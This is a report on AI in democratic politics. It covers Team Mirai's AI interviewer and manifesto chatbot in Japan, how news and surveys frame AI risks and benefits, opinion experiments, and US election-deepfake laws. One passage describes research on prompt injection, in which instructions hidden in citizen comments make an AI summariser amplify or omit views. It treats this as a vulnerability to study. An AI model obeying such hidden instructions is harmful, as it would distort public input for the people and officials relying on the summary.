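Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as a 33-year-old independent. He posted his platform on GitHub, a website where programmers suggest changes to each other's code, and invited the public to suggest changes. An AI avatar trained on the platform answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the campaign and the tools that grew out of it. Schneier and Sanders interviewed Anno and openly admire him, so their figures are more useful than their opinions of him.

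| Election | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Tokyo, July 2024 | more than 150,000 | about 2% | Fifth of 56 candidates |
| Upper house, July 2025 | 1,517,890 | 2.56% | 1 seat |
| Lower house, February 2026 | 3.97 million | 6.9% | 11 seats |

The upper-house figures come from *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), an engineer's notes on the campaign, and the lower-house figures come from Asia Times (2026). Both are for the proportional vote, in which people choose a party rather than a local candidate. Team Mirai won all 11 of its lower-house seats in the proportional vote, though it fielded only 14 candidates and aimed for five seats, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Team Mirai Secures 11 Seats in Its 1st Lower House Election* (2026). The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won a landslide in the same election and holds 316 of the 465 seats.

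### The AI interviewer

Team Mirai sets up a chatbot to interview people about one subject, often a bill before parliament, and posts a link on social media. Anyone who follows the link can have a written conversation with the chatbot, which asks for reasons as well as opinions. In October 2025, one person spent 40 minutes discussing a bill to shrink the Diet, Japan's parliament. The chatbot asked whether they supported the bill, why a smaller parliament would better reflect the popular will, and what they would think if the cuts fell on proportional seats. The respondent, who supported the bill, eventually put the details aside and said that the Diet had to show it could reform itself, a reason an ordinary poll would have missed.

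The app's own dashboard recorded more than 8,200 interviews by 7 December 2025, totalling about 5,000 hours. The total had reached about 8,000 hours by March 2026. The December figures give an average of 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders found that most of the conversations were short. The app may count time when nobody is typing. Nearly a third of the 5,000 hours went to the bill on the size of the Diet, which produced about 36,000 messages, or roughly one every three minutes. In the October interview, messages came about once a minute. The number of interviews is therefore a safer measure of interest than the number of hours.

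AI then reduces the messages to a short list of findings. The summary on the size of the Diet lists 13 findings, each linked to individual comments, and the party publishes the interviews in anonymous form. Readers can therefore check the summary against what people wrote, which the Habermas Machine's participants could not do.

### A manifesto that answers questions and takes suggestions

In 2024, anyone who wanted to change Anno's platform had to know how to use GitHub. The party later built a chatbot that lets voters describe their ideas in ordinary language. The chatbot writes each idea up as an amendment and files it, and the party accepts or rejects it. A related system answers questions about the party's policies. According to the engineer's notes, it gave 24,309 answers during the 2025 campaign.

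The chatbot brought in far more suggestions, but the party adopted a much smaller share of them. The engineer counted 104 proposals in the 2024 campaign, of which Anno adopted 85. In 2025 there were 8,559, and the party adopted 192 directly and drew on 95 others. Schneier and Sanders give higher figures for 2025, about 9,700 suggestions and 348 accepted, perhaps because they counted later.

By their figures, the chatbot filed 98 percent of the suggestions, and the party accepted 190 of those, or about one in 50. It accepted 158 of the roughly 200 that people filed without the chatbot. Many of these 200 probably came from staff and experienced volunteers making technical corrections, so the gap doesn't show that the party ignores ordinary voters. Still, the party will probably reject an idea that someone submits through the chatbot.

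The best-documented success came in July 2024, before the chatbot existed. A GitHub user suggested that Anno's health policy include public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that can be dangerous for newborns. Anno accepted the change within a day, and the user could see the new text in the platform. Schneier and Sanders write that the policy later became national, but Anno had lost the election by then, and they give no evidence that his platform influenced the government.

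The party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions for the 2026 election, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

### Apps for volunteers and for following parliament

Action Board gives volunteers points for helping the party and ranks them on a leaderboard. By late November 2025 it had recorded more than 240,000 actions by more than 19,000 users, and shortly before the February election it was recording about 100,000 a day. Handing out leaflets and reposting a message both count as actions, so the total is a poor measure of how much work volunteers did. At least one rival, the Democratic Party for the People, has launched its own version.

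The party's other main app, Mirai Gikai ("gikai" means "assembly"), explains the bills before the Diet, answers questions about them and lets people submit opinions. The party reported that the app had 440,000 views in its first two days. Team Mirai publishes the code for its tools so that other parties can use them, and Anno said that the LDP had agreed to adopt Mirai Gikai and a tool that shows how a party spends its money. Japan's public subsidies for political parties pay for some of the engineering, and Team Mirai's share rose from roughly $1 million to about $5 million a year after its success in February.

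### What Anno took from Taiwan

Anno credits Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, with inspiring his approach. Tang helped set up vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers ran outside the government. It used Pol.is, software that lets people write short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. Users cannot reply to statements, which prevents back-and-forth arguments. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that win support in every group.

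These discussions influenced Taiwanese law. A 2015 discussion about the ride-hailing company Uber helped shape rules that opened the taxi trade to apps but required drivers to be licensed and insured. Another contributed to a 2017 law that lets companies test new financial services under supervision. However, the government was free to ignore the results.

Tang later built a similar platform, Join, inside the government. After visiting Taiwan, Anno concluded that Join had shrunk because it lost its best-known champion and its engineers when Tang left office. He wants tools that keep working without a charismatic leader, and wants people to see what happens to their suggestions so they don't lose interest. Team Mirai still depends on Anno, who leads the party and was the interviewer's lead engineer when Schneier and Sanders wrote about it.

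Team Mirai's tools also lack one strength of the Taiwanese method, which uses Pol.is to show which positions people with different views share. The Japanese tools collect suggestions and reasons and leave the party to weigh them.

### Who takes part

*Debugging democracy* (2026), a profile of Anno in *The Economist*, describes his supporters as mostly young professionals in cities. The Japanese newspaper *Sankei* pointed out the party's low vote share outside Tokyo, according to 명 (2026) in the Korean daily *Seoul Shinmun*. People who follow a link from Anno's social media account are probably even less typical of Japan, where almost 30 percent of people are 65 or older.

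Anno accepts that the users are not a representative sample and says he doesn't treat their comments as votes. He uses the tools to find ideas and perspectives he might have missed. That is a good answer for proposals like the RSV one, which has the same merits whoever suggests it, but it doesn't help with concerns held only by people who never open the app, such as older villagers.

One person can also submit many opinions to Mirai Gikai. In *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, an interview for the Korean edition of HuffPost (조, 2026), Anno said the party plans to check users against My Number, Japan's national identity system. This would stop one person from posing as many, but not from trying to manipulate the AI that reads the comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this kind of attack using data from a British deliberation experiment. An attacker hides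 instructions to the model in an ordinary-looking comment to make the summary amplify one view or omit another. The links from Team Mirai's findings to the original comments would help readers catch a false claim, but not an omission.

### Who decides

The party decides which suggestions to adopt. On tax, the main issue of the 2026 election, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions and then campaigned to keep the consumption tax at its current rate. It proposed a tax credit for families with children and lower social insurance contributions instead.

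This limits how far the tools shift power to voters, but letting the users decide would be worse, because a few thousand volunteers would then be writing policy for a party that almost 4 million people voted for. Anno is answerable for the manifesto, and voters can reject it. He could explain more clearly why the party turned down the other 98 percent of the chatbot's suggestions, because people can't easily tell whether a suggestion was considered and rejected or just ignored.

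### Did the tools win the votes?

Few voters can have used the tools. Even if each of the 38,000 questions in the 2026 campaign had come from a different person who then voted for Team Mirai, those people would have supplied only 1 percent of its votes. The tools could still have helped indirectly, by attracting press coverage and making the party look modern. The party's videos reached far more people, with about 7.9 million views on its official YouTube channel in the 2025 campaign.

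Anno offered another explanation on election night. Team Mirai was the only party that opposed cutting the consumption tax, and he said this may have attracted people who thought a cut unnecessary. Almost every other party was competing for voters who wanted a cut, so even a small minority who didn't could have given Team Mirai several percent of the vote.

The party did especially well among voters with no party loyalty. Sanders and Schneier put its share of the proportional vote in this group at 11 percent, while 명 cites an exit poll by the newspaper *Asahi* that gave 28 percent. The figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and neither shows whether the tools or the tax policy attracted these voters. Other parties are adopting the tools without the tax policy, so later elections may show more clearly how much the tools matter.

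An earlier Japanese candidate who proposed a much larger role for AI did badly. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018 on a promise to let AI guide the city's decisions. The press called him the "AI mayor", but he came last of three candidates with about 4,000 votes, and his vote fell when he ran again. Tama is one city, and its mayor was popular, so this is weak evidence about what voters think of AI in government. Still, unlike Matsuda, who asked people to trust a machine's judgement, Anno asks them to trust his own after AI has helped him hear from them.

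### In parliament since February 2026

The party has had little influence on the consumption tax, the issue that may have won it the election. Two of its members joined a cross-party council on social security and tax, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, *社会保障国民会議 第15回実務者会議 議事要旨* (2026). In July, the governing parties proposed cutting the consumption tax on food from 8 percent to 1 percent for two years. Opposition parties on the council rejected the plan and called for benefit payments instead, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Opposition Parties Reject Tax Cut Proposal* (2026). Anno publicly urged Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to change course. The lower house nevertheless passed a temporary cut in the food tax on 6 November, according to Nippon.com's calendar, *Cronología de noviembre de 2026* (2026).

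Team Mirai could matter more in the upper house, where the governing parties lack a majority. It had already made a policy agreement with the LDP there in autumn 2025 and voted for the supplementary budget. According to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026), some observers think the government is using the party to pass its bills, while the party says it cooperates with either side case by case. Its bargaining power is limited because the LDP alone holds the two-thirds of the lower house needed to override the upper house on ordinary bills.

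Team Mirai's policy is not to boycott debates, but it joined an opposition boycott in mid-2026. Committee chairs had been using their powers to push bills forward without the opposition. One of those bills would reduce the number of seats in parliament, the subject that had drawn many people to the AI interviewer. Anno said on television that the handling of bills and debates had serious problems and was nothing like what he had seen the year before, according to J-CAST ニュース's *チームみらいはなぜ、審議拒否に加わったか* (2026). A government with a large majority can rush a bill through even if an opposition party has done a good job of consulting the public about it.

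The party has made more progress on how the Diet works. Anno and the LDP's Masaaki Taira lead a seven-party study group. In July it submitted six proposed reforms, set out in *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), to the speakers of both houses. The proposals include AI tools for the Diet's research staff, with a person checking the output, and remote attendance for members who are ill or have just had a child. They would also let members use laptops and tablets in the main chamber, which 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries already allowed in both full sessions and committees in 2019. J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」* (2026) reports that the LDP drafted its own plan in October to allow tablets there, with limits on going online, and that Anno cheered the news on social media.

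Anno also says that opinions submitted through Mirai Gikai have led to questions in parliament, and that the government's answers changed policy in some cases. He didn't name the policies in the HuffPost interview. A named example would be the best evidence that the tools affect more than the party's own manifesto.

### When AI helps citizens write the laws

Team Mirai leaves the final decision to elected politicians, but in some countries citizens can propose a law and force a national vote on it by collecting enough signatures. David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, argued in January 2026 in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI could overwhelm this system. Collecting signatures used to take years of work by volunteers, so a campaign needed an organisation and committed supporters to get on the ballot. AI can draft the law, find sympathetic voters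 and tell volunteers where to go, which makes the process much easier.

Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI model with hidden backers exploits anger about immigration and the economy. It drafts a law to deport undocumented migrants en masse and gathers the signatures in days. AI personas posing as mothers and retired soldiers then flood online forums, a fake recording of a politician spreads, and the law passes with 58 percent of the vote. Altman's own research treats such votes as "safety valves" for public anger, but in this scenario the vote causes the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent.

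The scenario is fiction, and its last step is the least certain, because a chatbot's effect on opinions mostly fades within months. Getting on the ballot is easier, since a campaign only has to find people who already agree and persuade them to sign. Chatbots did this well in the British petition experiments. Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 signatures and one in five people it contacts would normally sign, so it has to contact 500,000 people. If a chatbot does the persuading and raises the rate to 35 percent, an increase within the range those experiments found, the campaign has to contact only about 286,000.

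Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. These would make a campaign's methods easier to see, but wouldn't slow it down. A fixed period of several months between the signatures and the vote would give opponents time to organise and journalists time to trace the campaign's funding. Raising the number of signatures required would be a worse remedy, because it would mainly hurt small groups that don't use AI.

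Japan has no national votes of this kind, so the danger there is smaller. But the study group that Anno co-chairs wants the Diet, which currently accepts only paper petitions, to accept electronic ones with signatures verified through My Number. Verification would keep out fake signatories, but not real people recruited by an AI campaign. Since a petition to the Diet can't force a vote, a flood of them would mostly take up officials' time and make it harder to notice the ones that people had organised themselves.

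## News coverage, surveys and experiments: how threat and benefit framings affect opinion

Few citizens have used anything like Team Mirai's interviewer or the Habermas Machine, so most people's views on AI and democracy depend heavily on what they read and hear. Critics such as Simon and Altay say this material overemphasizes the dangers. Their complaint matters if they are right about the coverage and if the emphasis changes what people believe or which laws they support. Researchers have only rough evidence about the coverage but have run several careful experiments on how such messages affect opinion.

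### Which dangers the news reports

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles about AI that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that described a good or bad effect of AI and to list every harm in them. The model listed 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles and sorted the harms into seven kinds. Its labels mostly agreed with the researchers' own for 300 harms they had sorted themselves.

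The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned three of the seven kinds. One article can count under several.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse, including disinformation campaigns | False or misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 18.4 |
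| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 15.4 |

American and South African journalists wrote most about harms such as job losses and inequality, while those in the other four countries wrote most about deliberate misuse. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, counted harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About a quarter mentioned economic harm, and 18.5 percent mentioned deception and manipulation, especially in politics. Only 7 percent mentioned threats to humanity's existence, much less than critics of such coverage might expect.

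Neither count measures how often journalists write about AI concentrating power, which is the danger behind both coups and gradual disempowerment. In the 27-country study, the researchers created a category for harms to the structure of power but left it out of the results because GPT-4o classified it so poorly. They suggested placing authoritarian uses of AI within a much broader category of societal risks.

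Both studies counted only harms, but their intermediate figures give a rough idea of the balance between harms and benefits. In the six countries, 20,935 articles described some effect of AI, and 59 percent of these mentioned at least one harm. In the 27 countries, the share was 50 percent. The remaining articles were presumably favourable, and some of those that mentioned a harm will have mentioned benefits too. These figures suggest that news about AI in general is mixed.

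The estimate is rough because GPT-4o made mistakes at each step and the researchers could retrieve only a fraction of the articles they found. In the six-country study they retrieved 17.5 percent, since the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. The figures also cover every subject in which AI turns up, from medicine to the stock market, so they can't show whether coverage of AI and democracy is much more negative.

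Right-wing and left-wing American news outlets reported different dangers from AI. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles by outlet, using political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Deliberate misuse appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36 percent from left-wing ones, both higher than in the centre, although the right-wing figure rests on only about 460 articles. Right-wing outlets wrote about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda and suppress conservative opinion, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content and baseless claims of voter fraud. Both reported that AI-generated falsehoods could mislead voters. Readers on each side could therefore conclude that AI threatens democracy mainly by helping their opponents.

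### What scholars and company leaders emphasise

Claims about expert writing have less evidence behind them. In *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (2025), Nasi, a political scientist at the University of Bologna, says that debate about AI and democracy "predominantly centers" on threats such as misinformation and polarisation, and that scholars and the public have paid less attention to how AI might ease democracy's problems. He reviewed the literature and supports the claim with examples rather than a count.

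His impression may well be right, but his own review suggests that scholars may write less about benefits partly because they have fewer results to report. He describes parliaments that already use AI, such as Estonia's, which transcribes its meetings with it, and India's, where members can hear speeches in their mother tongue. But he concedes that there is no definitive evidence that AI can greatly improve public services, and that New York's chatbot for residents reportedly suggested illegal actions. In an earlier set of interviews, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that popular stories about AI are polarised and owe too much to science fiction, a complaint that applies to hopeful stories as well as frightening ones.

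Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written one long essay on AI's benefits and another on its threats. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines AI curing diseases, reducing poverty and improving government. In it he explains why he had previously talked mostly about risks. This seemed more useful to him because he expected market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people decide to do. He also worried that praising his own industry's products would make him sound like a propagandist.

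*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers dangers including AI systems that act against people's wishes, individuals who use AI to make biological weapons, mass unemployment, and governments that use AI to seize or keep power. Amodei counts AI companies among those who might abuse it. The two essays are poor evidence of how experts in general weigh AI's benefits and dangers, and Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see AI.

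Amodei's reason for emphasising risks over benefits is fairly strong for medicine, where a company that finds a cure can sell it, but much weaker for democracy. Team Mirai gives its code away, and no company stands to earn much from helping citizens deliberate. Amodei also wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by default, and he suggested using it to make courts fairer and help citizens find common ground. If these benefits won't arrive by default, people need to argue for them as much as they warn about the risks.

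### What people say in surveys

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people a similar question in February and March. In both surveys, about a third of people chose the option that the good and the bad would be equal.

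| Survey | Effect of AI | Negative | Positive | Equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | On society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | On you personally over 20 years | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Overall | 42% | 17% | 32% | 9% |

Survey results depend on how the question is worded. In both surveys, pessimists about AI's overall effect outnumber optimists by about two and a half to one. But in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected the reverse, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Fewer people are in the middle in this poll, so the shares expecting harm and good both look larger.

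People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the Pew survey, 49 percent of adults used chatbots. More than half of these users (28 percent of all adults) said chatbots helped them stay informed, while 5 percent of all adults said chatbots hurt. The users who felt better informed may be wrong, since participants in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

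In the latest poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which presents the same September poll, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. About half think promoting innovation is as important. People who find AI useful can still want it to arrive more slowly, so these answers don't mean that the public sees no benefits.

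Young adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots, yet they have become more negative about AI. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 47 percent of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. Across all ages in the Annenberg survey, however, 34 percent of heavy users were negative about AI, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

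None of these polls can show whether news coverage caused the worry, because people also learn about AI from employers, friends and their own use of it. To isolate the effect of a message, researchers have to control who sees it.

### Why researchers measure risk and benefit separately

Suppose two people rate AI's risks and benefits from 1 to 7. Anna gives both a 6 because she expects new cures and mass unemployment. Tom gives both a 2 because he expects AI to change very little. If a pollster asks only whether AI will do more harm or more good, both will say about equal, although Anna cares a great deal about AI policy and Tom doesn't.

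A single scale also can't show why a warning changed someone's opinion. If Anna reads an alarming article and raises her risk rating to 7 while her benefit rating stays at 6, she will now say that AI does more harm than good. An experimenter with only that answer couldn't tell whether the article had made her see more risk or less benefit.

Each year since 2023, Research!America has asked Americans to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. In January 2026, 60 percent of those aged 18 to 24 picked the risks, while 57 percent of those aged 25 to 34 picked the benefits. This kind of question is good for tracking a trend, and the share picking the risk statement has risen in every age group. But a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults perceive both risks and benefits, which a forced choice doesn't let them say.

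Measuring perceived risks and benefits on separate scales can also reveal results that a single scale would hide. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. As the researchers had predicted, people who saw large benefits supported these uses more strongly. People who saw large risks also supported them more strongly, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but necessary. If they had subtracted risk from benefit to get a single score, the two results would have partly cancelled out.

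A 2023 German telephone survey let its 1,506 respondents call AI a risk, an opportunity or both. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers and found that people who saw risk and people who saw opportunity formed their views differently, one group more along ideological lines. An argument that persuades one group may therefore not persuade the other.

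Perceived risk matters to lawmakers because people who see more risk from AI tend to want more regulation. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83 percent of Americans who expected AI's effect to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did even 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants read a short text that presented the benefits and risks of AI evenly, then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI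 as risky. It appeared in every country, though in China it was too small to rule out chance.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges such risks, quotes their view that "narratives about existential risks are not constructive" when they spread fear. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for attention to present harms and complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories and industry-funded groups. Some critics add that stories about all-powerful machines benefit technology companies by drawing attention away from what the companies are doing now.

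Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

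Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be, though not every experiment included all three questions. In both the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Belief that AI could cause present harms did not fall. It rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, while the increase in the third was weaker and could have been chance.

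One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. When they repeated the measurement in the third experiment, on 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

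Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe and would be about as serious. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that people need to understand present and future dangers at the same time. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can do this.

These results are less direct evidence about long-term threats to democracy. The frightening headlines presented AI as a danger to humanity, not as the tool of a president with loyal robots or of a state that no longer needs its taxpayers. Warnings about threats to democracy might well have similar effects, since nothing in the results suggests that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others. But a warning about a coup implies that people are to blame, so readers may judge it by party loyalty, which they wouldn't do with a warning about extinction.

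### Alarm about disinformation and satisfaction with democracy

Warnings could do harm even if they distract nobody. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, worry that people who think liars have manipulated the voters will see no reason to accept an election defeat or listen to the other side.

An experiment in May 2022 divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. The first read an article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. The second read a version that cited the same studies along with others showing that disinformation has limited reach and effects. The third read nothing. Everybody then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7.

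The control group already rated disinformation as a very big problem, at 5.6 on average. The alarming article raised this rating by only 0.17 points, probably because there was little room left, while the balanced article lowered it by 0.81. People who read the alarming article also became 0.19 points more willing to let governments and technology companies restrict speech online, and 0.19 points less satisfied with how American democracy works. The balanced article had neither effect.

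Those last two effects are small and uncertain. The plausible range for each runs from almost nothing (0.01) to a little under 0.4 points, and neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ask others to check the result on satisfaction. They had feared more dangerous effects, but readers of the alarming article were no less willing to accept election results or support open debate, and no less likely to prefer democracy to other systems.

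In a pilot study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed each article to about 50 people and asked how big a problem it described. The alarming article scored 6.7 out of 7 and the "balanced" one 2.2, so readers evidently took the second to mean that there was not much to worry about. The experiment therefore came closer to comparing alarm with reassurance, and it can't show what effect a middle position would have.

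In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested three messages about misinformation on 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. An alarming message called it an imminent threat to democracy, a balanced one acknowledged the threat and stressed what individuals can do, and a reassuring one played the threat down. In their preliminary results, the alarming message raised the perceived threat and left people more polarised than the other two did, but none of the messages significantly affected satisfaction with democracy.

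The two experiments therefore gave different results on whether alarm makes people unhappier with their political system. The difference between the countries may explain this, since Americans had spent years accusing each other of spreading fake news. It could also be chance, which is the simpler explanation given how weak the American result is.

### Deceptive campaigns and support for banning AI

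Both of those experiments dealt with disinformation in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports three studies about AI itself, conducted in the spring and summer of 2024. In the first, 1,199 Americans judged tasks that campaigns give to AI. Deepfakes that attack an opponent worried 72 percent, but 54 percent worried even about using AI for transcription, and 53 percent thought that using it for transcription broke the norms of campaigning. People's judgments of these uses varied with how much benefit they saw in AI and, separately, with how much risk they saw.

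In the second study, 1,985 people read about deceptive uses of AI, its use in running a campaign, or its use in reaching voters, or, in the control group, read nothing. In the control group, 29 percent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 38 percent of those who read about deception. People who read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives, but they didn't think elections were less fair or think worse of the parties.

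The third study tested whether deceptive use of AI would make people like the responsible party less. The researchers randomly assigned 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents to read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive, to read the same about Republican candidates, or to read nothing. Even supporters of the accused party agreed that this broke the norms, but respondents of every affiliation liked the party no less for it. Democrats again became more willing to halt AI, whichever party was accused. Republicans were more willing to begin with, at 39 percent against 28 percent of Democrats.

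| Experiment | What people read | Perceived danger | View of democracy | Support for restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, US, 2022 | Alarming article on disinformation | Up 0.17 of 7 points | Satisfaction down 0.19, barely significant | Limits on speech up 0.19 |
| Eberl and colleagues, Austria and Czech Republic | Alarming message on misinformation | Up | Satisfaction unchanged | No result given |
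| Jungherr and colleagues, US, 2024 | Examples of deceptive campaign AI | Worry up | Perceived fairness of elections unchanged | Halting AI up from 29% to 38% |

The clearest pattern, shown in the last column, is that alarm increased support for restrictions in both American experiments. The evidence that alarm damages faith in democracy is weaker, since one experiment found a borderline effect and two found none. The three are not exact replications, because two measured satisfaction and the other measured views on the fairness of elections.

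Jungherr and colleagues regard the rise in support for a ban as a problem. A campaign can gain from deceiving voters without losing popularity, while everyone who uses AI is left with sweeping rules. The researchers want regulation that targets only deception. That makes sense if deepfakes are the worry, since a fake video of a senator is a poor reason to stop research on AI that might find new drugs. But whether 38 percent support for a ban is too high depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be determined by an opinion experiment. Someone convinced by Forethought's account of coups might think the number too low and still wish people had a better reason for their view.

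### Messages about benefits

Researchers have given benefit framing less attention than threat framing in these experiments. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group only good news about AI, but their article gives estimates only for the extinction headlines, because it is about distraction. Their data are public, so other researchers can estimate the remaining effects. The positive headlines covered AI's capabilities in general, so even a clear result wouldn't show how people respond to good news about AI and democracy.

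Indirect evidence suggests that good news about AI might change opinion more than bad news. In 2022 the alarming article about disinformation barely changed the views of people who were already alarmed, while the reassuring one changed them almost five times as much. Americans are now about as worried about AI as those people were about disinformation. The danger is that reassurance is just as persuasive when it is wrong. A cheerful article in 2004 about the internet and democracy would have had the Pew Research Center's backing, but would have missed the closing of local newspapers.

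Eberl and colleagues found that a balanced message, which described the threat and then told people what they could do about it, made people more willing to speak up against misinformation and improved how they felt. The message was about a danger rather than a benefit, but the finding suggests that writers can warn people without leaving them helpless.

In a direct test, some people would read an article on, say, the Habermas Machine, some would read one on AI-enabled coups, some would read both, and some would read neither. Researchers would measure perceived risk and perceived benefit separately, and survey the same people again a month later.

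### From one article to public opinion

All of these experiments measured opinions right after people read one short text. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to build up, because the public hears such warnings constantly. They cite an American study that followed people over time and found that those who thought they saw more misinformation later became more cynical about politics. But cynical people may also be quicker to see misinformation. Effects can also fade: in the chatbot experiments, only about a third of the change in opinion was left after a month. Outside a survey, people also hear hopeful messages as well as frightening ones.

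The participants were mostly paid members of online panels, which matters less for comparing randomly assigned groups than for estimating what a whole country thinks. A bigger limitation is that survey answers can differ from behavior. People can agree that AI should stop without giving anything up, and a voter who agrees may still choose a candidate based on taxes or immigration. The party study gives reason to doubt that opinions carry over into votes, since people condemned the deception but liked the parties behind it as much as before.

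The 2022 experiment is the easiest for critics of alarm to overgeneralize. It supports the view that alarm about falsehoods makes people more willing to restrict speech, but it took place six months before ChatGPT's release, and neither article was about AI-generated fakes. Any claim that warnings about AI and concentrated power have the same effect is a guess, especially because those warnings often call for limits on governments rather than on speakers.

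None of these experiments took place in a newsroom or a parliament. A survey respondent can rate deepfakes and extinction as equally urgent, because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. An editor with one front page or a committee with a few hearings a year has to leave something out, so one risk could still distract from another there, even if that doesn't happen among readers.

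## AI policy in the United States in 2026: which risks and benefits drew action

In 2026, American politicians received far more warnings about AI than they could act on. Of the dangers to democracy, only election deepfakes led to laws in most states. The White House concentrated on AI systems that hack or help people make weapons, and voters in dozens of towns and counties turned against data centres. None of these measures is designed to stop a leader from using AI to stay in power, although who controls AI came up as an issue in the midterm campaign.

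### Deepfake laws in 31 states

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). California and Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others followed in 2024 or later. Twenty-eight of the 31 require a label. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a label. No federal law covers deepfake political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

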